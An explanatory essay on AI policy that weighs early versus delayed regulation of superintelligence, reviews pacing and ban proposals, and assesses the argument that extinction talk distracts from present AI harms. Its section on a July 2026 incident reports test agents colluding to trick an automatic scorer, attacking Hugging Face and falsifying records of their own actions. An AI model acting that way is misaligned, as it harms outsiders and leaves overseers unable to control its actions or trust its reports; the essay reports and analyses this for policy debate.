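Precautions that a government can mostly undo are worth taking even when an early disaster is fairly unlikely, but expensive precautions against an improbable danger can usually wait. The example also assumes that late precautions work as well as early ones. If late precautions would leave more than 19 per cent of the danger in place, acting now is better even with no chance of an early disaster.

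The assumption that waiting reveals the truth is hard to defend for superintelligence. Experiments on weaker systems can raise or lower the 5 per cent, but people may not be able to find out whether they can control a superintelligence until one exists. Waiting for evidence has no value if the evidence can come only from the disaster itself.

### Who gathers the evidence?

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or unnecessary measures if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared for harm or unable to prevent it, especially if AI's abilities jump suddenly. The experts mentioned ways to ease the dilemma, including early-warning systems and safety measures that take effect when particular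 evidence appears.

Three AI researchers, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, took the argument further that year in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence but object to a standard of proof so high that governments neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. They also point out that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies did this in the 1960s, and a tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Oil companies did the same in the 1980s.

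AI companies also hold much of the evidence about AI, and they decide what to test and what to publish. A government that waits may therefore learn little. The three researchers propose that the first rules should aim to produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for such rules, including model registration, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

This is a good answer to anyone who opposes all regulation until the evidence improves, because these rules would improve it, but it is not an argument for stricter rules. The history of tobacco also doesn't show that AI companies are hiding a known danger, since some of their leaders now talk about the danger more than most politicians do. But a company that gives general warnings about extinction may still not disclose that the product it is about to sell failed a safety test.

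### The case for waiting

A rule made too early can protect the biggest companies from competition, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in sales and small firms cannot. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar effect in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), a study of Europe's data protection law, the GDPR. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to drop smaller suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

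An early rule may also cover the wrong systems. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at mathematics and, by most estimates, took less than half that many calculations to train. European officials can correct this mistake by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A treaty that fixed the same threshold would be much harder to amend.

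The loss of public trust may last longest. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu in February 1976, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than forty million people. The pandemic never came, and the programme stopped in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. The head of the agency behind it lost his job. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Officials could have stored the vaccine and started injections only if the virus showed signs of spreading.

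The policy writer Anton Leicht applies similar reasoning to superintelligence in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He expects the most important decisions to come between the spread of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Until then, he thinks, voters will not support measures on the necessary scale, and nobody will know enough about the technology to design them. He thinks most specific proposals so far have been inapplicable and easy to misinterpret. He would rather prepare governments to decide well then, by limiting the damage to jobs, spreading access to AI between countries, and making sure officials understand it. Otherwise, mass unemployment or a war over AI could leave governments unable to decide sensibly.

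Leicht explicitly assumes that the period between the two will last years, and excludes a rapid intelligence explosion from his argument. If takeoff lasts a few months, the moment he is waiting for will be over before a parliament can pass a law. His own comparison, to the Vajont dam in Italy, also illustrates the danger of delay. Its engineers ignored signs of danger under pressure to finish. The dam held, but thousands of people died in 1963 when a landslide into the reservoir sent a huge wave over the top. The engineers had evidence before the disaster, but by then so much money and prestige depended on the dam that the evidence was not enough to stop them.

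There is also useful work to do between drafting detailed rules and waiting. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to work out which direction policy should move in, without settling how far. For instance, people disagree about how much international cooperation is desirable, but if superintelligence makes a failure to cooperate more catastrophic, nearly all of them should want more cooperation than they otherwise would. One suggestion is that governments practise cooperating on existing global problems, which would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never came. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn admit that turning such directions into concrete policies will take further work.

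### Tasks that cannot be left until later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and that several tasks cannot wait for its help. Some people expect superintelligence to make most preparation pointless, because if it is hostile, nothing else matters, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some tasks. For example, searching for new drugs by hand matters less if AI will soon do it far faster.

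"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares the coming acceleration to the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. But people would not negotiate ten times faster just because technology advanced ten times faster. Three years of treaty talks would see as much technical change as thirty years do now, so the talks would need to begin before the acceleration did.

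Some problems would also arise before AI was capable enough to solve them. A politician or company head might use a moderately advanced system to seize power, and would then control the better system that came later. Other opportunities to act close because early decisions can set lasting precedents. The philosophers expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

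Their most original example is an agreement that rivals will accept only while neither knows who will win, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything could instead agree to take a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and wealth. The average share is the same, but most countries would prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth much more to them than the last. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for example, the guarantee is worth 45 per cent as much as total control, and the gamble only 20 per cent.

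It would also have no selfish reason to honour an agreement it had already signed, and perhaps nobody would be strong enough to force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that such promises are very hard to make credible, and hope that AI itself will help. For now, the argument supports starting talks early much more than it supports expecting an agreement to hold.

The urgency of other policy tasks depends on when superintelligence arrives. Electing responsible leaders and training civil servants to use AI make sense if it is five years away, but if it is fifty years away, most of those people will have retired by then. A precedent in space law or a rule against autonomous weapons might still be in force. A government that is unsure of the date therefore has more reason to begin with tasks whose results last.

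### Current proposals, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

Legislators and AI companies proposed various measures in 2026. The table compares what would happen to each type if the danger turned out not to be real.

| Measure | How a government could undo it | What it could not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and outside evaluators | Repeal the rule and reassign the staff | Fees, working time and any secrets that leaked |
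| Limits triggered by a measured ability | Raise the threshold, or never reach it | Very little before the trigger, and some progress after it |
| Tools for slowing development | Leave them unused | The cost of building them |
| A compulsory wait between models | Shorten or drop it | Time, and possibly a lead over rivals |
| A ban on superintelligence | Repeal it, if there is a majority for that | Whatever benefits people missed, including lives |

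Reporting duties and evaluators pass the test easily. They produce evidence, and people who learn to examine one kind of AI system can use most of their skills on the next, which makes them the kind of general-purpose resource that Ord wanted early. The main danger is that officials and voters may assume AI systems are safe because there are many reports about them.

Limits triggered by AI's abilities follow the advice of Neustadt and Fineberg, since governments prepare them now and impose them only if certain signs appear. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something similar in a memo on 30 November 2026. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, developers would share limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse had proposed a trigger much like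 one of Sarma and colleagues' warning signs, AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Such a trigger helps only if the response is ready and somebody measures that share, and companies may dispute the figure when billions of dollars depend on it.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not call for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies on 28 July, and more followed.

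This is nearly a textbook case of option value, because governments would pay a modest price now to be able to slow development later, without yet deciding whether to do so. The letter does not specify who would decide, or on what evidence. The tools could also do some harm even if they are never needed, since a government could use equipment for monitoring data centres to watch or punish companies for other reasons.

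Governments can restrict AI even while they wait to write rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had restricted advanced models case by case, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Companies may find even an imperfect published rule easier to plan for than decisions like these. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to agree on a common pace without waiting for Washington (New York State Assembly, 2026), although the employees had already explained why this is difficult.

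### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI's abilities were improving too fast for work on the risks to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

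The first three of his principles are easy to reverse. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and the government could also block training or release. Delaying superintelligence by 90 days would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, based on the earlier estimate of lives lost to delay. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could continue with older models during the wait. They would also have some time to check whether the new model was trustworthy before it helped design its successor.

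*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will begin by trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, few companies will accept a 90-day wait unless the law makes their rivals wait too.

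David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses adapting small models cannot. VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when people can download and alter them. But that is a reason to extend the rules to the companies Sacks is worried about, which makes the problem he describes worse.

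His objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits cost small companies proportionately more. A wait that applies only to frontier models burdens the leading companies and gives others time to catch up, but the power to block training could protect companies that already have a powerful model. Legislators could answer much of the objection by exempting small developers, but the rules would then miss some dangerous models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) shares Amodei's concern about a commercial race but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

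*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, to a system of official approval. He told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability has an advantage because courts respond to actual harm, so legislators do not have to predict it. But it works only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay. At the American government's value of $14.2 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion, more than any company is worth. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a prominent writer on AI risk, quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei asks for regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz still considers even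 the best safety practices Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A narrow list of precursors may miss the dangerous system, but broadening it brings in products that millions of people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

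Supporters of a ban can also argue from option value, because a future Congress could lift a ban but nobody can be sure of switching off a superintelligence. On this view, building superintelligence is the irreversible step, and a ban keeps the choice open. The argument is sound but limited, and it is strongest for a ban that covers only superintelligence.

But bans can last much longer than the reasons for them. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025, after engineers had spent years developing quieter aircraft. Repealing a ban on superintelligence after fifty years would not help anyone who had died in the meantime for lack of a cure. The ban might also fail to keep the choice open if other countries kept building.

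Congress could limit the first problem by having the ban expire unless legislators renew it. People who fear extinction would probably want a ban that continues until legislators vote to end it. The two versions differ most when Congress is deadlocked, because superintelligence would then become legal under the first and stay illegal under the second.

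## Why do critics say that speculative risks take resources from present harms?

Critics say that talk of extinction draws money, staff and lawmakers' time away from people AI already harms, and that AI companies benefit when attention shifts away from those harms. Some add that people who are suffering now should come first regardless. These versions of the distraction argument need different evidence. The claim about companies has some support, while the claim about money depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. The word "speculative" has also become less accurate since July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being told to.

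### The harms critics have in mind

The open letter of March 2023 that asked developers to pause for six months cited a paper on the dangers of large language models, informally called "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's authors were not pleased. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Some of their examples are quite specific, such as workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. (Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's team on AI ethics. Both lost their jobs after a dispute that began with the same paper, though Google maintains that Gebru resigned.)

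*AI and the falling sky*, by five bioethicists (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), adds harms in medicine, policing and hiring. In one preliminary study it cites, the language model GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on the patient's race or gender. People can also lose out because they are missing from the data. In 2018 an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, generated none.

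In one of the worst cases, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

People can see that present harms are wrong without a forecast, and most of the remedies are familiar. The victims also tend to have little influence, so if governments turn their attention elsewhere, the victims will struggle to get it back. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

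### Money and staff

The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay that making extinction a global priority would necessarily divert resources from privacy, cybersecurity and workers. That holds if the budget is fixed. But research on existential risk takes money from work on AI's present harms only if its donors would otherwise have funded that work, and many would not have.

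Much of that money came from effective altruists, who try to use the best available evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of them are also longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority. Jecker and colleagues note that MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that this view favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would invest in "anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the money would have gone to malaria nets, the people who lose it are children in poor countries rather than job applicants whom a hiring program rejected, which is a different and possibly more serious charge.

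The claim about staff is easier to believe, because a researcher who can tell whether a language model is deceiving its users could probably also test it for racial bias, but has limited time. However, some of these researchers would otherwise have been improving advertisements. The claim holds only if work on extinction risk recruits mainly people who would otherwise have worked on present harms.

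### The attention of lawmakers and the public

Governments can pass a limited number of laws each year. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to focus on one subject at a time. Lennard (2026) complains in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking the public to ignore data centres and AI in war. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) regret that policymakers "who should know better" are accepting a story that the three writers attribute to Big Tech. They think people who fear AI and people who promote it both believe that its development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

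Concern about extinction would draw attention away from discrimination only if the two competed with each other more than either competes with taxes or immigration, and if ministers who became alarmed about extinction did not then take more interest in AI generally. Jecker and colleagues cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58 per cent worried that AI could entrench bias and 55 per cent that it could make fraud easier. But the poll was about AI as a tool for science, so it is weak evidence of how those scientists would rank extinction.

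The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch takes a more moderate position. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing. This is easier to defend than the claim that superintelligence deserves no attention.

### What companies gain

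A *Nature* editorial of June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors wrote, in a passage quoted by Price, that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also thought it fuelled a race between nations and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Thorstad made a related case in a 2024 blog post, adding that politicians use the subject to distract from their own failure to deal with present problems.

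Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that an insider who warns that a product could end humanity is also telling investors that no other product matters as much. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) focuses more on political power, arguing that leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable can also present themselves as the only people able to make it safe.

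Gebru combined the two points on 1 October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves so that they would not be "liable through existing laws". Two days earlier, six companies had signed the White House's voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", which is close to what she described.

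To show that companies gain from talk of extinction, though, critics need evidence that it gets them weaker rules than silence would. Companies that dismiss the danger also lobby against rules. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said in 2024 that existing problems with AI deserved our full attention, and one of Richards's co-authors was a vice-president at Google Research. The industry therefore presumably has no single plan to frighten lawmakers.

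Gebru and Sacks, the presidential adviser who opposed Amodei's plan for a federal law, both speak of regulatory capture but mean nearly opposite things by it. Gebru thinks companies want promises instead of laws, while Sacks thinks the largest ones want laws their smaller rivals cannot afford to obey. The September accord supports Gebru's account. Amodei's November plan, which asks for binding rules as well as liability, is closer to what Sacks describes. A company could want either promises or laws, depending on what else the government might do.

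### Do present victims come first?

Mitchell made the argument on moral grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Critics who argue this way don't need evidence about budgets, but they do need to explain why people AI is harming today have a stronger claim than people it might kill later.

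Jecker and colleagues offer two arguments for giving future people less weight than present ones. They say that ubuntu, a family of ethical ideas from sub-Saharan Africa, permits some partiality towards people alive now, much as a parent may favour a child. They also argue that if AI prevents people from ever being born, it does not wrong them, because they never exist. Both arguments reduce the weight of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, but neither applies to the eight billion people already here. If extinction came within a decade, as Hubinger says it could, almost everyone who died would be someone alive today.

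The contrast is then between identifiable and unidentifiable victims. Rescuers will spend millions to reach a trapped miner, even when the same money spent on ventilation would save several miners whom nobody could name in advance. Many people feel that this is right, but public health would be impossible if governments always acted that way, because no one can identify the children saved by, for example, a measles vaccine.

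A better reason for putting present victims first is that someone is wronging them. A company whose product discriminates ought to stop, and the existence of larger dangers doesn't excuse it. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". But this duty falls on the company and on whoever enforces the law against it. It gives a government no reason to neglect superintelligence, just as the duty to prosecute burglars is no reason to neglect flood preparation.

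### How Swoboda and colleagues answer the argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
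2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They ask whether each effect exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. They find most of the claims unsupported.

| Alleged effect | Their reply | Where the reply is weak |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom, in which annual funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | People worried about extinction were funding AI companies before ChatGPT |
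| Executives dominate policy debates | Powerful industries have always done this, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did | Executives who would be influential anyway can still benefit from the theme |
| Companies turn debate towards the future | Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate | A company can fix an embarrassing product and still tell lawmakers to worry about something else |
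| Politicians legislate for future systems | Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047 | He signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, a year later |

Their reply about investment is the least convincing, because they write that there is "no evidence" of a causal link. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, led another of $580 million. Tallinn had given money to reduce existential risk for years, and Bankman-Fried had just launched a fund partly for that purpose. Both investments came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The sums are small compared with what AI companies raise now, but they helped establish one of the leading developers.

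Swoboda and colleagues also make the argument harder to defend than it needs to be. They combine four effects in one premise, but a critic could drop three of them and still show that executives have too much influence. They do not mention researchers' time in their premises, and they omit the moral version of the argument.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept that there could be "some" distraction. They say rules against current harms may also reduce later risks, and they cite a 2023 analysis suggesting that concern about extinction can draw attention to other AI risks. They also pointed to President Biden's executive order as a sign that politicians still cared about bias and fraud, but President Trump has since revoked it. The European Union has postponed its rules for AI in hiring and credit, while its rules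 for general-purpose models have gone ahead. Nobody has shown that fear of extinction caused either change, and late technical standards explain at least part of the European delay. Still, people are losing some of the legal protection against present harms that made Swoboda and colleagues optimistic.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the institute behind the pause letter. Anyone who discounts an executive's warnings because of the executive's interests should be equally suspicious of this paper, though Uuk's job does not make its replies wrong.

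### The burden of proof and common causes

Price, who would let people set aside a warning of extinction only if they were nearly certain it was wrong, doubts that the *Nature* editors could have assembled the expertise to be so sure. He also objects to their questioning the motives of scientists who gave the warning. People who dislike a message, he observes, often find fault with the messenger. (He too has a connection to declare, as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.)

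His rule does little to rebut Richards and colleagues, who support some research on extinction and deny only that it should rank with pandemics and climate change. A legislator could put the risk at 1 per cent and still conclude that the committee should spend its next hour on facial recognition.

Jecker and colleagues begin with a Buddhist fable, which they tell as a warning against panic. A hare hears a fruit fall, decides that the earth is ending, and starts a stampede, but a lion stops the animals before they run into the sea. But in the traditional story, the lion then takes the hare back to find out what made the noise, which is roughly what Price recommends. Jecker and colleagues themselves end by asking for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside everything else.

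Others think that the two concerns have common causes. In a 2019 passage that Price quotes, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that future decisions about technology "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher similarly argued in 2023 for studying short-term and long-term risks together. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. On Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, fraud and misinformation could be early stages of a catastrophe, so people who reduce them are already working on existential risk.

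The overlap is greatest where both dangers come from companies rushing to release systems they do not understand before a rival can. Training people to resist AI scams, which Richards and colleagues recommend, might also help protect them from manipulation by a more capable system. But making hiring programs fair would not make a superintelligence with the wrong goals any less dangerous.

### Measures that serve both, and measures that divide them

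| Measure | Against present harms | Against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Brings injuries and discrimination to light | Brings early failures of control to light |
| Independent audits | Check products for bias and poor security | Check models for dangerous abilities |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters carelessness, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe |
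| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff reveal abuses | Lets staff reveal ignored warnings |
| Thresholds for computing power | Miss most harmful systems, which are small | Single out the most powerful models |
| Cleaning training data | Reduces bias and abusive output | Probably helps little |
| Limits on open weights | May protect monopolies and hinder outside scrutiny | Keep dangerous models where their makers can withdraw them |

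The first four measures serve both purposes only if lawmakers write them broadly. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which would not normally include a hiring tool that rejects women. The EU's AI Act counts violations of fundamental rights among serious incidents, so it covers more of what the critics care about. Audits have a similar limit, because someone who can compare hiring rates between ethnic groups may not know how to tell whether a model is concealing an ability. But both kinds of auditor need a legal right to examine the system.

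Whistleblower protection perhaps has the widest appeal. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint to American financial regulators, in which employees said OpenAI's agreements discouraged them from reporting safety risks. A law that protected those employees could also protect researchers in Gebru's position at Google, but SB 53 mainly covers warnings about catastrophic danger.

Thresholds for computing power neither harm nor help the victims of small systems. The Dutch tax program needed only a minute fraction of the 10^25 calculations at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The pause letter had the same gap, since a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on sale with its existing faults.

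Swoboda and colleagues give data cleaning as an example of a trade-off. A developer who worries about bias and toxic language may prioritise it, while one who worries about a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goals may think it ineffective. Data cleaning can also reduce one present harm while adding to another, because the people who look through violent or abusive material to make a chatbot polite are often the traumatised workers whom Gebru and colleagues want to protect.

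The conflict over open weights is harder to resolve. Richards and colleagues accept that restrictions make sense for preventing an AI system from spreading beyond human control, but warn that they could hinder transparency and competition policy. Companies can meet some demands for transparency without publishing weights, such as Gebru and colleagues' request that they disclose their training data and model design. But a university with its own copy of a model can run it without relying on Google's goodwill, which also means Google could not take the model back if it turned out to be dangerous.

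### The July 2026 break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave many AI agents a cybersecurity test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, many of them about how to trick the automatic scoring. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer at the time of the 2023 statement. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

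METR found that some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined and always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely to deceive people.

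Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and acknowledges that its safeguards failed. Outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their review and could remove confidential details. They used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material, and did not assess the safeguards or what happened after 13 July.

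Critics had used "speculative" for several different claims. One was that AI systems might work together against their instructions and harm outsiders, which has now happened. It is still a prediction that people will build a superintelligence and that it will escape their control for good. The agents that did the harm were far from superintelligent. Their attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because, according to METR, they had already worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted. METR says they kept looking for other ways to cheat because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

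But the incident weakens a common reassurance that people would notice the danger from a superintelligence and switch it off. OpenAI was testing systems much less capable than a superintelligence, and it failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

The computer scientist Cal Newport sees mainly negligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" from such companies, but no catastrophe. He also blames their belief in superintelligence, arguing that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. This is a more serious accusation than distraction, because it makes the pursuit of superintelligence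 a cause of present harm.

Newport is also confident that superintelligence is many innovations away, if it is possible at all. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI have mostly predicted wrongly and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Forecasters have made many mistakes, but recently they have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, so their errors are a poor reason to worry less.

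The incident has divided the political left, which includes many supporters of the distraction argument. Jacobin, which published Seymour's essay, also published a reply to this view. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, cites the break-in as a reason to take the danger seriously even though companies exaggerate. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, calls for fear and aggressive regulation.

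Gebru and colleagues' rule that builders should answer for what they build applies to this case as it does to any hiring program. The disagreement is about what would prevent another case like it. Better isolation and a large bill for the damage might be enough if the cause was carelessness. But if it happened because developers train AI systems to get high scores and the systems learn to get them by any means, a more capable model might escape better isolation too.

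## Does attention to future risks in fact reduce attention to present ones?

Warnings about future risks probably don't reduce the general public's attention to present ones, at least in the short run. In three large experiments, people who had just read warnings of extinction worried about AI's present harms roughly as much as people who had read nothing. American states have also passed many more laws on deepfakes and chatbots than on catastrophic risk. But nobody has properly measured whether concern about extinction diverts donors' money, researchers' careers or lawmakers' time from present harms, and critics complain about such diversions at least as often as they complain about effects on public opinion.

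### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test, three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British. Some read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

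Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
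|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are increases. The sixth, in the second experiment, is a fall of 0.42 points, and the distraction argument predicts a fall. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number. After the correction, only the first increase in the table, of 0.18 points, was clearly significant. The fall just missed the usual threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and the published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely there.

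The headlines made readers believe more strongly that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and they worried most about bias, misinformation and job losses.

Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because few people can believe that human extinction would matter no more than biased software. The impact question may have measured something vaguer, such as how seriously people take a subject.

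A larger problem is that the ratings didn't require participants to choose between risks. Someone can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a legislature has limited time to divide among bills. Asking people to divide $100 between two charities would have been a closer test of the disputed claim. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article reports only the ratings. The experiments also tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, while critics are worried about the effect of years of publicity.

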